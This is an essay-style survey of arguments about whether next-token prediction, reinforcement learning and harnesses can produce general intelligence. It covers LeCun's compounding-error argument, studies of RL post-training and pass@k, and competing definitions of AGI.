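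Yann LeCun has a more general objection. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the slides in which he presented it. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, 37% of 100-token outputs stay correct, but only 0.7% of 500-token outputs do. Reducing e to 0.001 keeps 61% of 500-token outputs correct, but only 0.7% of 5,000-token outputs. On this argument, better training only increases the length at which most outputs become incorrect.

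Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from one. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

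The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a text on the right track still goes wrong at 1% of tokens, but a text on the wrong track recovers at 10%. The chance of being on track then settles at 10/11, or about 91%, however long the text becomes.

Whether models can recover from their errors is still disputed. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model can't roll back an early error by itself. A plain autoregressive model can't delete a token, but it can write that a step was wrong and redo it, so the final answer can be right even though the text contains a mistake. A harness can help by running tests or a proof checker and returning the error message to the model. AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that pass a computer's check, which would be practically impossible if every token had a 1% chance of a fatal error.

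When Liu and colleagues first had their models generate long planetary orbits, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the models learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, the orbits stayed close to the true ones, even though the models still generated them one position at a time.

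The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Most of the others follow from grammar or nearby words. If only those 9% can ruin a 500-token answer, each with a 1% chance, the answer stays correct 64% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if the share of decisive tokens stays at 9%. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the share falls in longer texts, but they don't measure this directly.

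Nor does dropping independence always help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which mistakes left in the text make later mistakes more likely:

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q is the error rate when everything so far is correct, qₜ is the rate at step t, and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 1% and c is 0.01, the rate at step 100 is about 2.7%. The paper uses this formula as an illustration and doesn't fit it to data. Miranda proposes testing models with and without recovery against the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but reports no results. LeCun's formula describes a process that can't recover from an error, and autoregressive generation doesn't have to work that way.

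### A shortcut learned from correct answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own objection concerns training. Their path-finding task uses a star-shaped map, with several branches leading out from a centre. The model receives all the connections in scrambled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one branch. It must list the points on the way from the centre to the goal.

A person would probably start at the goal and trace the branch back to the centre, but the model has to begin its answer with the first point on the branch. During training it predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, a practice called *teacher forcing*. Once it has seen the first point, it can find each later point by looking up the only connection that leads onward. It therefore learns to follow connections without ever learning to choose the branch.

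With five branches of five points each, a model that has learned only this shortcut guesses the first token and predicts the other four perfectly, so its average loss is less than half a bit per token. When it generates the whole path by itself, it picks a random branch, follows it without a mistake and reaches the goal one time in five. LeCun's formula doesn't describe this failure, since the only error comes at the first token.

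More training of the same kind doesn't help much, because the shortcut leaves only the first token from which the model can learn how to choose. But when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the model listed the path from the goal to the centre, it learned the task easily, still by next-token prediction. The difficulty came from combining that objective with an order of writing that hid the reasoning. In some cases the model could also learn the original order when they hid the correct earlier tokens during training, so that it had to predict the whole path without them.

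*Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) extended the idea to tasks with many good answers. In one task, a model had to produce new pairs of "siblings" from a network of relationships and then name their common parent. Choosing a valid pair requires settling on a parent first, but the parent comes last in the text. Models trained to predict the next token tended to repeat examples from the training data, while models trained to predict several tokens together produced more answers that were both valid and new. These small artificial tasks show that a model trained on next-token prediction can fail to learn the plan a task requires, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) surveys five families of methods that try to avoid such problems, including some that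 predict blocks of tokens or write a plan before the text.

### What intermediate steps make possible

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if its training text includes the right intermediate steps. A linear predictor simply scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the earlier ones.

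The proof relies on computers doing complicated things by repeating simple ones. If the training text records the result of every operation, each new token follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. The predictor learns the rule, and the output procedure applies it as many times as needed.

To decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, one can write a running answer after each bit, using 1 for "odd" and 0 for "even". For 1011, the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, so the total is odd. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the current bit, and it is 1 when the two differ. A linear rule can't determine in one step whether two bits differ, but it can determine whether at least one of them is 1 and whether both are. If the text records these two results, a second linear rule can compute the answer from them.

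Producing one token at a time is an advantage here because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing intermediate results lets it continue the calculation over as many tokens as it needs. Errors can accumulate over these steps, so Malach's proof requires the error rate at each step to be low enough that the sum over all steps is small. An error rate of 0.001% per step, for example, keeps the chance of any error over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. Longer calculations need a lower error rate per step, and therefore more training examples.

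The theorem makes the strong assumption that someone or something already knows how to calculate the function and has written out the steps in the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's training answers left out the search for the right branch, so their result is consistent with Malach's. If each answer had begun by tracing the path back from the goal, the model could have learned to do that first and then copy it in the required order.

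Much human writing leaves out the steps too. A published proof seldom includes the failed attempts, and a diagnosis may not include the reasoning behind it. Malach's theorem shows that producing one token at a time doesn't limit a predictor to simple functions, but not that a model trained on ordinary text will discover procedures the text leaves out. Premise 2 depends on that second claim if "no ceiling" includes new discoveries.

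### Traces of the objective

Training a model to predict likely text may affect its performance even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where one task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

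The effect shrank in GPT-4's successors. In 2024 the same team tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Still, o1 was more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was likely text. Current agents can avoid the problem on ciphers by writing a short program, which works equally well on any message. We can't infer from McCoy's two studies how large the effect is in the models of 2026, but its persistence in o1 suggests that heavy reinforcement learning had reduced the influence of pretraining without removing it.

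## How much of the ability comes from prediction and how much from later training

According to Premise 1, the abilities of today's systems come from next-token prediction. But developers also train those systems with reinforcement learning and run them inside a harness, so we need experiments that separate the contributions of all three.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an unusually clean experiment. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

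Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 complete attempts at each question, and a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against tests. Suppose that a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer.) The method, called GRPO, then scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

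advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, without any information about which steps were good. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

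On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers used the most common answer from several attempts. The model's solutions became much longer during training, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although nobody had shown it how.

The base model's 15.6% is its average on a single try, which doesn't show what it could solve with more tries, so we can't conclude from the scores that reinforcement learning produced most of the ability. DeepSeek credits pretraining with giving the model "plausible solution candidates" for reinforcement learning to select from. It also notes that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so some of what the base model learned by prediction may have come from the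 post-training of other models.

### One bit for a long attempt

A right-or-wrong result gives at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If 1% of attempts succeed, the average is 0.08 bits. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts, so the results carried less than a megabyte of information in total. During pretraining, the base model had received feedback on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or nearly three million tokens for every attempt.

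The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that moving to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Karpathy likewise holds that language models get most of their supervision from imitating human text.

The amount of feedback in training is a poor measure of how much ability it produces, since few pretraining tokens depend on hard reasoning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning has such a large effect when it provides so little information. The post rules out the explanation that the model's attempts are simply better data, because fine-tuning a model on the same attempts token by token isn't orders of magnitude more efficient. Reinforcement learning may need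 to add little information because the base model already has most of the required ability.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how few of a base model's tokens have to change to match the gains from reinforcement learning. Their base model, with 4 billion weights, solved 10.0% of AIME math problems per try, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

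The 96% figure doesn't measure prediction's share of the ability, because an inserted token changes everything the base model writes after it. The combined solutions were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit, so the trained model had learned which choice to make at each point. But the base model already had most of the skill needed to carry out those choices.

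### What base models can solve with many tries

Researchers often measure what a model can find at all with *pass@k*, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first on 20% of tries and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its average is close to 100%, while the trained model's is 50%. The training makes the model much more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

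In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

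Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test that fits this conclusion. The base model solved, within 64 tries, all 29 problems that a model had got right only after reinforcement learning.

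The same experiments make it harder to separate the contribution of prediction from that of later training. Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a small model learns to predict, token by token, the solutions of a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many tries both were given. It had learned its new abilities by next-token prediction, but from text written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning.

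*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the inference from falling pass@k scores. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards), a model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the single-try score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

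During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method could learn from such problems because it counted a wrong answer as −1 and made it less likely. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to depend partly on which problems the developers keep training on.

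### Abilities the base models did not show

Knowing everything a base model was trained on makes it easier to tell whether a later ability is new or was already present but rare. For this reason, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language of rewriting rules, such as one that allows "dff" to shrink to "b". In pretraining, the model was trained on random chains of single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to shrink a long string to one symbol, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

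The researchers made the harder problems too long to solve one step at a time within the limit of 256 tokens, so the model had to combine steps. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink to "a" in one move, but the pretraining text contained no such moves. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 tries. The combined moves became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a short run would have missed them.

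Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to predict its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt can include an invalid move that did no harm, and a model that learns by imitation copies that move too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, where invalid moves are more common, so it makes those moves less likely.

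Pretraining still mattered a great deal. In another version, the model saw shrinking steps about as often, but they followed one another less often. Reinforcement learning then seldom produced the combined moves. So the model needed to have read sequences of steps before it could learn to compress them.

The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The researchers first fine-tuned it on single steps. With reinforcement learning, it then solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

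Other studies also find that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills, but their results differ on how far this goes. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models gain new skills by composing old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) reports more limited gains. Training raised accuracy on one kind of pattern problem from 6% to 22%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

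For agents, the results favour reinforcement learning more clearly. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models on tasks that take many turns, such as writing code and querying databases. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base models as the number of tries grew, unlike in Yue's experiments. Yet their individual actions were no better on average. On coding tasks, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, that rose to 67.3%, and the trained model finished 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the base model. Much of the gain therefore came from recovering after errors, which the compounding-error argument assumes a model can't do. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had only a few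 turns.

Long tasks also make it harder to tell whether training created an ability or made an existing one more likely. Suppose a base model gives each of the 50 actions in a successful run a probability of 70%. It would readily choose each action, but it would produce the whole run only about once in 56 million tries. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with pass@k, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether a base model "already has" an ability therefore depends on how many tries we allow. A model that needs 64 tries plausibly has the ability in some sense, but saying so of a model that needs 56 million has little practical meaning.

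### Tools, notes and teams

A harness can change what a system achieves without changing any weights. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved a combinatorial puzzle 4% of the time when it reasoned in a single line of thought, and 74% of the time when software had it explore several lines, evaluate them and backtrack from dead ends.

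Pass@k shows why this can work. If a harness has a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program, it can run many attempts and keep one that passes, so a model with a high pass@256 can solve most of the problems. In the two-problem example, a base model with such a harness would beat the trained model, though it would use up to 256 times as much compute per problem. Without a checker, the harness may be unable to tell which answer is right. A team of agents can also divide up the search or check each other's work, even if every agent runs on the same model.

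Qureshi and colleagues go further, arguing that neither prediction nor post-training can produce AGI, because the model lacks lasting memory, contact with the physical world and an architecture suited to structured reasoning. They propose systems of specialised modules that share memory and communicate. But their own example shows that a fairly simple harness can supply some of what a predictor lacks, with the predictor still providing nearly all of the system's ability.

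Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he finds support in OpenAI's Astra model, which scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99% with a different harness. According to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, Astra kept compact notes as it worked, recording the level, the positions and lengths of moving parts, and which control did what. Marcus calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic models of the world. He adds that his reaction is very tentative, that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works.

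One reply is that a trained predictor wrote the notes, so the symbols are part of the text it learned to produce, much as a person can do algebra on paper without a part of the brain just for algebra. The notes do support Marcus's claim that explicit symbols help with such problems. It would count against premise 1 if engineers had to build the symbolic part by hand, but the notes don't show that they do. A harness that runs programs or checks proofs is a better example of a hybrid, because people wrote the interpreter and the proof checker, and the performance of agents that rely on these tools comes partly from conventional software.

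### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think that human text can't take AI much further. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in that data. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on what happens in the world rather than on a person's judgement of whether an action looks good.

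The best precedent for learning without pretraining is AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without any human games. One side wins every game of Go, so even random play produces useful feedback. Random text doesn't, because with the K2-Horizon vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 20-token answer at random is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. A language model has to be able to produce plausible solutions before this kind of training can work, and at present it gets that ability from pretraining.

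Another difficulty is the amount of computation reinforcement learning requires. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need about 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to get the same gain as letting a model use 100 times more computation on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate is limited.

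Silver and Sutton's position is about where the training data comes from, which is a separate question from the training objective in premise 1. A model can learn from experience by predicting records of successful attempts, as the distilled model did and as the K2 Team's models did with agent trajectories. If most future training data came from agents' own work, human text would matter less, but models might still learn much of their ability through next-token prediction.

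### Three versions of premise 1

The strongest claim is that prediction alone suffices. Yue's results come close to supporting this for short problems with a reliable checker, since base models could find most of the solutions. But the claim doesn't explain the abilities of today's systems. Base models rarely produce those solutions on the first try, and in the experiments with rewriting rules and logic circuits they hardly ever solved the harder problems, even in 1,024 tries. Distillation leaves open whether prediction would suffice with the right training text, but so far much of that text has come from models trained with reinforcement learning.

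The experiments best support a weaker version, that *prediction is the necessary base* for current methods. GRPO learns nothing from a question that the model always fails, and Abdulsalam and colleagues got combined moves only after the right kind of pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point. On one task, a base model learned the desired behaviour in only 10.0% of cases with sparse reward and in 48.8% with more detailed feedback.

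The weakest version, that prediction is one ingredient, is certainly true, but it understates how much the other ingredients depend on prediction. We can't give each a percentage, because their effects multiply more than they add. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek's score by 62 points, but without pretraining there would have been almost no correct attempts to reward. Premise 1 therefore holds if it means that prediction made the later training possible, but we can't argue from it as if next-token prediction were the only objective that produced these systems.

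## What counts as general intelligence

According to premise 3, the systems developers build on next-token prediction are generally intelligent. Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about this premise if they define general intelligence differently.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about machines that rival the human brain and can do almost any job that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel. That book put more weight on self-understanding and on learning to solve new problems. Definitions still differ over whether to measure what a system can do or how well it can learn.

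Six test cases make the differences easier to see: a pocket calculator, a chess program, a young child, Marie Curie, an octopus, and an oracle that answers any question correctly but otherwise does nothing.

### Definitions that compare machines with people

The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues has the least demanding of the main definitions. In the passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, their starting definition is a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". This requires breadth (competence in many fields) and depth (real skill within them), both judged by the standard of ordinary people. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic. A generally intelligent person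 doesn't have to be good at everything. Marie Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, would still count if she knew no contract law.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

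| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
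| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

A system gets a general rating at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what many earlier writers meant by AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts this level as its definition of AGI and predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

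"Competent" is harder to reach than it sounds, because each task's comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill. Suppose the list contains 100 specialised skills, from Mandarin to tax law, and a typical adult has 20 of them. That adult can't reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the list, and neither could Curie. The same adult could do so on a list of everyday tasks. The choice of tasks therefore determines whether "Competent AGI" means matching an ordinary person or having a wider range of skills than anyone alive.

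*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by requiring the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

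GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the name of someone met the day before. GPT-4 also got zero for reasoning, vision and hearing. GPT-5's next lowest scores were 3 points for speed and 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, a higher standard than having a college degree. Many people we consider generally intelligent would score lower. A deaf person, for example, would lose most of the points for hearing.

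Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, prefer to score a system on each faculty separately rather than give it a single total. They propose ten somewhat different faculties, including attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They discuss, for example, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage that. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the share is larger, but it is still less than half. Requiring a machine to be at least average at everything is therefore stricter than requiring it to resemble an average person.

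OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues like that this can be measured, but they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Economic value also doesn't require intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

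### Definitions based on learning and reward

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks intelligence shouldn't be measured by skill, because a developer can produce skill with enough data or program it in by hand. In 2019 he defined intelligence as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). The measure takes into account what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two players with similar starting knowledge reach the same strength at a new game, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this standard. The ARC Prize organisation likewise treats AGI as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently.

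It is difficult to judge a language model's intelligence by how efficiently it learns from experience. The model reads far more text in pretraining than any person could, and if all of that counts as experience, it is a very inefficient learner. But it can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and a human child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Whether the model counts as an efficient learner therefore depends on how we compare pretraining with evolution.

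Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a requirement for general intelligence. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but Chollet would say we also want to know how well each would do at a game they had never played.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid comparisons with people altogether. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

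Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
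- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight Solomonoff induction gives to programs. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in a 10-bit environment adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. The same reward in a 20-bit environment adds about a thousandth as much. An agent therefore needs to do well in most simple environments to get a high score. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low. A basic learner that only records which actions earned rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

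Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can find K for every environment, and K also depends somewhat on the programming language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter defend it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. People expect 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The example shows that we use simplicity to make good guesses, but not that a problem should count half as much for each extra bit in its description.

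### The six cases

The table applies each definition to the six cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since the sources discuss only some of the cases.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Young child | Marie Curie | Octopus | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Not yet, read strictly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues ("Competent AGI") | No | No | No | Depends on the tasks | No | Only if it can learn new skills |
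| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No | No | High score, perhaps below 100% | No | Unclear |
| Chollet | None | None if people programmed its skill; low if it needed millions of games | High | High | Some | Low if it can't learn |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Very low | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on whether its answers control actions |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | No | No | No | No |

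All the definitions exclude the calculator and the chess program or give them a very low score, so great skill at one thing is not enough for general intelligence under any of the definitions.

A six-year-old can't do most of the cognitive tasks that adults can, so a strict reading of several definitions would deny general intelligence to every young child. Chollet's definition gives a more natural answer because it measures learning rather than current ability. Legg and Hutter treat the disagreement as one about whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They reason that an agent may succeed immediately only because it has experience, and may succeed eventually just by trying a vast number of solutions, so they view intelligence as learning as quickly as the problem allows.

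Curie fails OpenAI's test because no individual outperforms other people at most kinds of work. The charter describes something closer to a skilled workforce, and Morris and colleagues place its definition at their "Exceptional" level. It may be a good definition of an economically important technology, but a system could fail the test and still have the kind of intelligence that a person has.

An octopus can learn to open a jar and can coordinate eight flexible arms, which no human has to do. These abilities count for almost nothing under definitions based on human tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure could in principle score the octopus fairly, but it may not favour humans much. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people.

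The oracle is the case most like a language model without a harness. Chen and colleagues accept it as intelligent, comparing current models to the Oracle of Delphi. OpenAI's charter excludes it because it isn't autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues test cognitive abilities rather than autonomy, but according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions of this kind leave open whether performance on request is enough. An oracle that couldn't remember yesterday's conversation would also lose points for memory on their test. Legg and Hutter criticise tests that involve no action, since success in the real world requires more than being "an insightful spectator". Yet a simple harness could repeatedly query the oracle for the action that would earn the most reward and carry it out. The combined system could score very high, although all its intelligence would come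 from the oracle.

The harness also affects how a system's memory is judged. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day might therefore pass the first group's memory test but still lack long-term memory in the second group's view.

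### The view that nothing has general intelligence

Some critics reject the concept of general intelligence itself. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported LeCun's argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. In a paper with LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other humans, when a fairly ordinary program now plays much better. They say we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice most of the problems we can't solve. They also call the usual definitions circular, because these define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it.

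Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

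They are right about the fraction. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, rules for answering "yes" or "no" to each one. Almost none of these rules has a pattern that would let anyone predict new answers from old ones. But if generality means learning all of them, nothing could have it, and the word couldn't distinguish Curie from a calculator. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because with unlimited time and memory even a crude program that tries every possibility could solve a great many problems.

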